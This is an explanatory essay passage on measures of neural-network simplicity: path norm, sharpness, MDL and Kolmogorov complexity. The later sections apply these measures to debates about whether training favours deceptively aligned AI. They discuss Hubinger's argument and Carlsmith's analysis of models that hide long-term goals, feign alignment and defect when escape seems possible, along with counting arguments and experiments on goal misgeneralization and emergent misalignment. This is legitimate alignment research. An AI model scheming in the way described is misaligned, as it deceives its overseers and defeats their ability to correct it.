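Under worst-case scoring, a measure fails if it does badly in even one setting. This is reasonable for a measure that is supposed to explain generalization in every setting. But a measure can also be useful within known limits, and Dziugaite and colleagues accept that any useful theory will have a limited scope.

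### Harmless changes to training

If a small change in training barely affects a network's accuracy, a measure that explains the accuracy should barely change either. Zhang and Louis call measures that violate this rule fragile. They examined the path norm closely because rescaling neurons does not change it, which should make it one of the more stable norms.

They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. With SGD, a standard form of gradient descent, the network had a test error of 2.2% and a path norm of 2,980. With Adam, another common optimizer, the test error was 1.6% and the path norm was 0.17. The path norm differed by a factor of about 17,000, while the error differed by 0.6 percentage points.

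Changing the learning rate or the optimizer can also reverse a measure's trend. In another experiment, Zhang and Louis corrupted a growing share of the training labels, which makes the data harder to learn. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as this share grew, but with a learning rate of 0.1 it rose. In long training runs, once the network had fitted all its training data, the path norm slowly fell with SGD but kept rising with Adam.

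These examples are more extreme than usual. For a broader test, Zhang and Louis trained networks of three architectures on two datasets, using seven learning rates, two optimizers and two rules for when to stop. They then took pairs of networks whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other. The table gives the factor by which each measure typically differed within a pair:

| Measure | Typical factor |
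|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
| Inverse of the margin | 1.2 |
| L2 norm | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from the starting weights | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 10<sup>28</sup> |

The path norm usually varies by a factor of about three. The product of the spectral norms is far less stable because changes in the layers' norms multiply together. Doubling the norm of each of 50 layers, for example, multiplies the product by about 10<sup>15</sup>. A good measure must be stable, but stability is not enough. Zhang and Louis point out that the number of weights, which is perfectly stable, is a poor measure of complexity for modern networks.

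Two networks with the same test error may compute different functions, and one of these may really be simpler. The audit includes a test that avoids this problem by comparing networks that compute the same function. In some networks, normalization makes the output independent of the overall size of the weights. Zhang and Louis prove that for such networks, a training run with a fixed learning rate has an exact counterpart in which the learning rate grows exponentially. The networks in the two runs compute the same function at every step, but the weights in the second are larger by a factor that grows with each step. If this factor grows by 0.01% per step, the weights are about 22,000 times as large after 100,000 steps. When Zhang and Louis increased the growth rate in experiments, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while the test error hardly changed.

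They suspect that fragility mostly affects measures of the weights rather than measures of functions. They prefer a measure based on the probability P that a network with random weights fits all n training labels, which is the total prior probability of the functions that fit. When the error is small, this gives an upper limit on the error of roughly ln(1/P)/n. For a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the limit was 14.2%, compared with a true error of about 3%. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way changed neither number much. Shuffling each image independently, which destroys the pattern, raised the error to about 49% and the limit to 53.2%. The path norm, a measure of the weights, was as low as 0.105 on the independently shuffled images and as high as 0.379 on the original ones.

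However, P depends only on the architecture and the data, so changing the optimizer does not change the limit. The limit therefore cannot explain why one optimizer generalizes better than another.

### Flat solutions that only memorize

Researchers can minimize sharpness directly with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. If flatness explains generalization, the flattest networks that fit the training data should generalize.

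*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) found that this depends on the architecture. In the paper's task, each input is a list of 30 numbers, each 1 or -1, and the label is the product of the first two (two-bit parity). The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and learn from 100 random examples. The paper measures sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which is proportional to the average rise in loss under tiny random changes to the weights.

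If the neurons have biases, two different networks reach the lowest possible sharpness. One has four active neurons, one for each combination of the first two numbers, and is right on every input. The other has a separate neuron for each training example, active only on that example. This network outputs 0 on the billion or so inputs outside the training set, so it is wrong on all of them.

The proof uses the fact that when a network fits its training data exactly and the loss is squared error, its sharpness is twice the average of |∇f(x<sub>i</sub>)|<sup>2</sup> over the training examples. Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Its squared length at each example is at least 2√31, or about 11.1, where the 31 is the 30 inputs plus the bias. The lowest possible sharpness is therefore about 22.3, and both networks reach it. The average includes only the training examples,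 so the memorizing network's errors elsewhere do not affect its sharpness.

The same calculation applies to the three functions of seven bits. If we write their inputs and outputs as 1 and -1 and train this kind of network on all 128 inputs, the lowest possible sharpness is about 11.3 for the constant function, parity and the random function. This minimum doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish between the functions.

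Wen and colleagues also trained networks with SAM to see which solutions it finds. Two of the four architectures include simplified normalization layers, which rescale the neurons' outputs to a standard size:

| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Layer normalization | No | Yes |

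The result for batch normalization relies on a theorem that requires an unusually complete training set, although SAM generalized without such a set. In the network with biases, SAM found flatter solutions than gradient descent with weight decay, but they generalized much worse. Weight decay has an advantage here because the two flattest solutions have weights of very different sizes. Excluding biases, the squared weights add up to about 45 in the four-neuron network and at least about 4,200 in the memorizing network. The second figure assumes that each neuron is active on only one of all the possible inputs.

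The result for the network with layer normalization is the most surprising. Some of its flattest solutions only memorize the training data, but SAM found one that generalizes almost perfectly. Low sharpness alone cannot explain this, since the memorizing solutions are just as flat. SAM must have some other bias that favours the one that generalizes, and Wen and colleagues do not know what it is.

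### Penalties that damage perfect networks

Another way to test a measure is to start with a perfect network and check whether minimizing the measure preserves it. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, did this for six formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules:

- a<sup>n</sup>b<sup>n</sup> contains strings of a's followed by equally many b's, such as aaabbb.
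- a<sup>n</sup>b<sup>n</sup>c<sup>n</sup> adds equally many c's.
- Dyck-1 contains balanced brackets of one kind, and Dyck-2 balanced brackets of two kinds.
- Arithmetic contains nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1)).
- Toy English contains sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

The networks were small and recurrent, meaning they read a string one symbol at a time and keep a memory of what they have read. At each step they output probabilities for the next symbol. For each language, the researchers had a "golden" network whose probabilities match the true ones. They took some of these from earlier searches and built others by hand.

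They then searched for networks with a low sum of training loss and a penalty. The penalty was the L1 norm, the squared L2 norm or, as in the MDL rule, the number of bits needed to describe the network. The description covers the neurons, connections and weights, and writes each weight as a fraction. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) explain the code for the fractions in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*. It uses 2b + 1 bits for a whole number with b binary digits, and one bit for the sign. The weight 0.1, or 1/10, takes 13 bits. The weight 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, takes 57 bits, although its L2 penalty is one-twentieth as large. A network can therefore store a lot of information in small weights while keeping its norm penalty low.

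The number of bits is not differentiable, so Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that score better. The starting population included the golden network. The table gives the percentage by which the final network's loss on test strings exceeded the best possible loss:

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
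| a<sup>n</sup>b<sup>n</sup> | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| a<sup>n</sup>b<sup>n</sup>c<sup>n</sup> | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Arithmetic | -0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The value for arithmetic can be negative because the test set is finite. With L1, L2 or no penalty, the final networks overfitted. They fitted the training strings better than the golden networks did but were worse on the test strings.

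MDL came closest to the optimum on every language, but it did not always keep the perfect network. On Dyck-2 and toy English, it selected networks that were about half the size and 2% worse. The smaller Dyck-2 network has a shorter total description because describing the network takes 252 fewer bits, while encoding the training strings takes only about 9 more. With enough additional strings, the perfect network would have the shorter total.

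In a second experiment, the search could change only the weights. L1 and L2 did about as well as MDL on the first two languages. On toy English, however, the final loss was 0.8% above the optimum with MDL, 12.7% with L1 and 39.3% with L2.

Abudy and colleagues also trained three golden networks by gradient descent. On Dyck-1, the loss ended 5.0% above the optimum with L1 and 4.4% with L2, but only 1.0% with no penalty. They could not use MDL in this experiment, so we don't know whether it would protect perfect solutions in ordinary training. They also used only one penalty strength, which engineers would normally tune. The golden network for Dyck-1 came from a search that minimized MDL, so it is unsurprising that MDL preserves it. The hand-built networks for arithmetic and toy English are a fairer test, and MDL shrank both by more than half with little or no loss of accuracy.

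Lan and colleagues tuned the training much more thoroughly, but only for a<sup>n</sup>b<sup>n</sup>. They tried 3,360 combinations of settings for an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. The best trained network handled strings correctly up to n = 72 but failed at n = 73. A hand-built LSTM is correct for every n, but it needs weights as large as 254 to keep its count stable. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, the lowest loss near the hand-built network was about 37,200, compared with 42 near the trained one. With the MDL objective, the lowest value was better near the hand-built network, at 3,920 compared with 5,880 near the trained one.

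The same study also found a case in which a norm penalty helped. Training without early stopping produced an overfitted network that was 65% accurate. Lan and colleagues searched near this network for the weights with the lowest loss under an L1 penalty of strength 0.5, which were 96% accurate. Minimizing the MDL objective in the same neighbourhood gave only 70%. Near the hand-built network, however, the same L1 penalty lowered accuracy from 100% to 96%, and doubling its strength lowered accuracy to 0%.

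### Why penalties often help anyway

A simplicity measure can still work after a good deal of optimization. Most training recipes include weight decay. Zhang and Louis note that SAM typically improves accuracy, and the effective-degree penalty improved it on several image tasks.

These successes are compatible with Goodhart's law, which concerns strong pressure on a proxy. But a defender of the law could explain any result by calling the pressure weak when a penalty helps and strong when it hurts. Statisticians also have a simpler explanation for why very strong penalties hurt: the network no longer fits its training data. The memorizing solutions with minimal sharpness are better evidence for the law, because they fit the training data perfectly and still fail on new data. One could test another measure by minimizing it as far as possible while keeping the training error at zero, and checking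 whether the test error starts to rise.

A penalty that doesn't help is only weak evidence against a measure. Jiang and colleagues point out that the penalty may make training harder, so that the measure doesn't fall. Gradient descent may also keep the measure low already, so the penalty adds nothing. A penalty that does help is ambiguous evidence too, because it can work for a reason unrelated to the measure, as SAM apparently does with layer normalization.

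### Would Kolmogorov complexity be immune?

K would avoid some of these failures. It depends only on the function, so rescaling weights doesn't lower it, and neither does changing the learning rate in a way that leaves the function unchanged. It also accounts for information stored in small weights, since a program has to contain or calculate every digit it uses.

K also gives some protection against accidental fits, because so few functions have short programs. Even a powerful search is very unlikely to find a program of L bits that fits many more than L random yes-or-no labels. A pseudorandom generator does not get around this, because matching n arbitrary labels would require trying about 2<sup>n</sup> seeds, and the successful seed would take about n bits to write down. The code that Abudy and colleagues used gives the same protection, which may partly explain why MDL did better than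 the norms in their experiments. Infinitely many functions can share a small weight norm, so guarantees based on norms need other arguments, which usually involve the margin.

If the goal is generalization, however, K is itself a proxy. Suppose the true function is parity on seven bits, but the training data contain only inputs with an even number of 1s. A constant function fits them all and has a very low K, but it is wrong on all 64 other inputs. If the training inputs were chosen at random, the chance that 20 of them would all have an even number of 1s is about one in a million. Minimizing K is therefore much safer when new inputs come from the same source as the training data than when they differ systematically.

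The choice of machine matters most when data are scarce. If a machine has one random table built in, a learner that minimizes K on that machine will choose the table whenever it fits the training labels. The table has a 1 in 8 chance of fitting three labels from an unrelated function, but only about a 1 in a million chance of fitting 20.

In practice, people would have to minimize a computable estimate of K, and selecting functions with low estimates can also increase the estimate's error. For example, a learner that minimizes Lempel-Ziv complexity would reject a function whose truth table consists of digits of π in favour of one with a more repetitive truth table but a longer program.

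## How does the choice of measure affect arguments about what goals AI systems learn?

Several goals can fit the same training data, just as several functions can. An agent trained on video-game levels with a coin at the right edge may learn to go right instead of collecting the coin, and only levels with the coin elsewhere reveal the difference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested whether agents that fail on such levels are incompetent, and found that they competently pursued an unintended goal that the researchers had never used in training.

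Some AI safety researchers expect training to favour unintended goals because these are simpler than the intended ones. But a goal can be simple by one measure and complex by another.

### Hubinger's argument

The best-known version of the argument concerns deception. An AI system might pursue a long-term goal of its own and do what its trainers want only so that training does not change that goal. Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, calls such a model deceptively aligned, and others call it a schemer. During training, it behaves exactly like a model with the intended goal, so the inductive bias of the training process has to determine which of the two models emerges.

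Hubinger imagines that a model consists of a world model, a planner and a goal, and compares three cases:

- An internally aligned model stores a full description of the intended goal.
- A corrigibly aligned model stores a pointer to the place where its world model represents the intended goal.
- A deceptively aligned model stores some other long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins forever. While running, it works out that it should do what its trainers want for now.

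The argument then has four steps:

1. All three models need the same world model and planner, so they differ in complexity only through their goals.
2. The intended goal is complicated, while a deceptive model can have the simplest long-term goal there is.
3. Training favours models that are simple to specify.
4. Training therefore favours the deceptive model, and more strongly as the intended goal becomes more complicated.

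Hubinger makes this argument for the case where similar training runs all reach the same simple solution. For the case where the path of training affects the solution, he argues separately from how quickly each change to the model improves its performance. In both cases, he assumes that the competing models perform perfectly in training. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) notes that Bayesian theory sometimes predicts a preference for a simpler model over a more accurate one. If so, a model could learn a simple unintended goal even when the training data count slightly against it.

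### Which steps need which measure?

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the argument at length and distinguishes two measures of simplicity. Rewriting simplicity is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten as code in a language such as Python. It is close to Kolmogorov complexity and, like it, depends on the choice of language. Parameter simplicity is the number of weights the network uses to encode the algorithm.

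Carlsmith suspects that many discussions also assume "simplicity realism", the view that simplicity is objective and that the various measures all track it imperfectly. He doesn't want to rely on this assumption. He also warns against "trivial simplicity", in which a hypothesis counts as simple just because it was probable to begin with.

Step 2 compares written descriptions of goals, so it relies on rewriting simplicity. Step 3 is easiest to defend for parameter simplicity, because an algorithm that uses fewer weights leaves more for other tasks, which should improve performance in training. Carlsmith finds this the most compelling reason to think simplicity matters. The experiments with random networks also support step 3, but they measured Lempel-Ziv complexity. Step 4 follows only if these measures rank goals the same way. Simplicity realism would make that plausible, but without it the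 argument needs separate evidence that the rankings agree.

Hubinger openly takes a realist view of Occam's razor. He accepts that deceptive models are slower, because they have to reason from their own goal to what the trainers want. But he expects simplicity to matter more than speed, since he thinks real-world data follow a simplicity prior. His evidence is that the smallest translation models able to fit their training data generalized worst. He treats the number of parameters as a measure of speed, because a larger network does more computation. Carlsmith treats it as a measure of simplicity, though he counts only the parameters that one algorithm uses within a larger network. The translation result is therefore weak evidence that simplicity matters more than speed. It could equally be evidence that using few parameters is a bad guide to generalization.

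Carlsmith points out that even if simple theories predict the world well, this gives little reason to expect AI systems to learn simple goals. A simple theory can succeed because the pattern it describes is simple. But unless some form of moral realism is true, there is no correct goal for a simple guess to match.

### A stored goal and a derived goal

Suppose two models share a world model and a planner, and behave identically in training. One stores a separate description of the intended goal, which takes 10,000 bits. The other derives the goal from its world model with a routine of 500 bits, which it has to run 30 times in a row. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes one parameter per bit and one layer per run:

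| Measure | Stored goal | Derived goal |
|---|---|---|
| Program length in bits | 10,000 | 500 |
| Parameters, if all layers share their weights | 10,000 | 500 |
| Parameters, if each layer has its own weights | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Rounds of computation | 1 | 30 |

An ordinary network needs another copy of the weights for each repetition, so the derived goal is simpler by program length but more complex by parameter count. It is also slower. If the routine had to run only 10 times, it would take 5,000 parameters, and the derived goal would be simpler by both measures but still slower. A network with only 20 spare layers could not fit the 30 repetitions.

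If the two models also agree on every other input, they compute the same function and therefore have the same K. Their rewriting simplicity differs only if the rewritten program keeps the redundant description of the goal, which a good programmer would delete. Using rewriting simplicity therefore requires deciding how closely the program must follow the network's own algorithm.

A model that derives the intended goal may be aligned or deceptive, depending on whether it pursues that goal for its own sake or as a means to something else. Hubinger argues that deception takes no extra weights, because the model already has a planner, whose conclusions exist only in the activations, the temporary values that a network computes while running. Carlsmith is less sure, because reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect could require additional weights, especially if the model doesn't cleanly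 separate its planner from its goal.

### How much simpler is an unintended goal?

Carlsmith roughly estimates how many parameters a deceptive model could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model. A deceptive model would save even less, because it also has to represent honesty to satisfy its trainers.

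The only remaining complexity is in pointing to a concept that the world model already contains. If the model kept its concepts in a numbered list, pointing to number 15 would take 4 bits and pointing to number 125,355 would take 17. For a list of 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, an efficient numbering needs at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, an intended goal of average complexity therefore needs at most about 50 more parameters than the simplest goal, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

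Carlsmith concludes that the difference is probably very small, but that conclusion depends on why simplicity matters in step 3. If it matters because it frees parameters for other tasks, 50 parameters are negligible. If each extra bit halves the probability that training finds a goal, as in a prior based on code length, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>. Carlsmith does not assume that training works like such a prior. Hubinger leaves the size of the gap open, but he thinks a disadvantage of 10 bits might be easy to overcome, while one of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

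If training strongly favors simple goals, and maximizing hydrogen happens to be the simplest long-term goal, then a model trained only to collect gold coins should also end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this. One could answer that concepts prominent in training become simpler for the model to pursue, but that would apply to the intended goal too.

### Counting functions or counting programs

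Carlsmith gives the simplicity argument little independent weight, and guesses that the extra reasoning scheming requires outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. He is concerned mainly because many different goals would make scheming worthwhile, while few would lead to good performance without it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for models that are somewhat better than human-level, understand their situation and pursue goals coherently.

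In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999<sup>99,999,008</sup> functions fit the examples, and nearly all are useless on other problems, as in the overfitting puzzle. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one.

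This is a decisive objection to counting functions. But in the discussion of their essay, defenders of the argument say they count ways of specifying a model, and that a simpler specification leaves more bits free to take any value. In the addition example, suppose every program is a million bits long and an addition routine takes 1,000 of them. If the remaining bits can be anything, about 1 in 2<sup>1,000</sup> programs adds correctly. A program that lists the 992 answers has to fix about 14,000 bits, so only about 1 in 2<sup>14,000</sup> programs does this, even if we include every way of answering the other problems. Counting programs therefore predicts generalization.

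It also defeats a second parody by Belrose and Pope, in which overfitting is simpler because the network can compute a constant function outside the training set. Such a network would still have to store the 14,000 bits.

Counting programs favours schemers if a model has a slot for its goal and almost any goal in that slot leads to good behaviour in training. One participant in the discussion therefore calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". They acknowledge that the argument assumes a model already capable of scheming, and that the extra computation is a point against such a model. The reply repairs the argument's logic, but it needs evidence that training treats a network's weights like the bits of such a program.

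The 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety* mainly objects that these arguments depend on the choice of space. Its example is Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a point along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint from anywhere in the circle. A commenter replies that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space. The post's author answers that most genomes for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce no legs, yet evolution often produces legs. We therefore can't infer much from a small share of the space until we know how strongly the process selects.

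For trained networks, one could estimate the share of weight space that corresponds to each goal. Scherlis and Belrose measured such volumes for networks that generalize well or badly, but did not compare networks with different goals.

Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network has a goal slot. They expect networks to learn many habits that depend on context, and regard a goal as a human summary of the resulting behaviour. A fully separate planner would be wasteful, because it would have to store information useful only for goals the model doesn't have.

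*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) offers some experimental support. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks, then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Both kinds of classifier failed, which suggests that the task had no fixed, easily readable location in the weights. The weights still contained the information, since running a network on examples of the two tasks would reveal which one it had learned. Networks this simple also provide little evidence about systems that plan.

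Belrose and Pope also raise an objection that measures simplicity by smoothness. Networks tend to favour smooth functions, but a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when subtle cues show that it can escape, so scheming is complex by this measure. However, as with text and code, a smooth function of the network's internal representation might still respond to a cue that is subtle in the input. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

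### Measuring which goals networks learn

Experiments can test which of several goals a network learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one object each, and another 96 on one object and then a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 attempts per pair.

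The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did, with the cross having the strongest effect and black the weakest. Hubinger had illustrated his argument with an image classifier that could use either colour or shape, and said that training always picks colour. The tasks are different, so both observations may be correct, but they show that guessing which feature a network will find simpler is unreliable.

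Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and reversing the stages could substantially change the final preferences. This is evidence against the view that AI systems learn the simplest goal that fits all the data, regardless of the order of training. However, the second stage often gave the agents no reason to abandon their earlier preferences. Brown and Young also measured which features influenced the agents but did not independently measure how simple those features are.

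In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied language models that become more broadly harmful after further training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Before this training, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt in the model's internal representation. After it, another model rated how evil the trained model's answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged -0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to produce more evil answers. For the original models, the correlation was only -0.07.

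The correlation of -0.73 is somewhat inflated because the researchers averaged groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Many layers showed the same pattern, however. The researchers also rewrote some of the training data in another format, such as by turning medical advice into computer code with the same content. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%.

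Distance in a model's representation measures similarity, not simplicity. In English, "give harmful answers" is a shorter rule than "give harmful answers to prompts that resemble the training data", but the models' behaviour was closer to the longer rule. Measuring the network's representation before training predicted much of this pattern, which a prediction based on the length of the English description would have missed.
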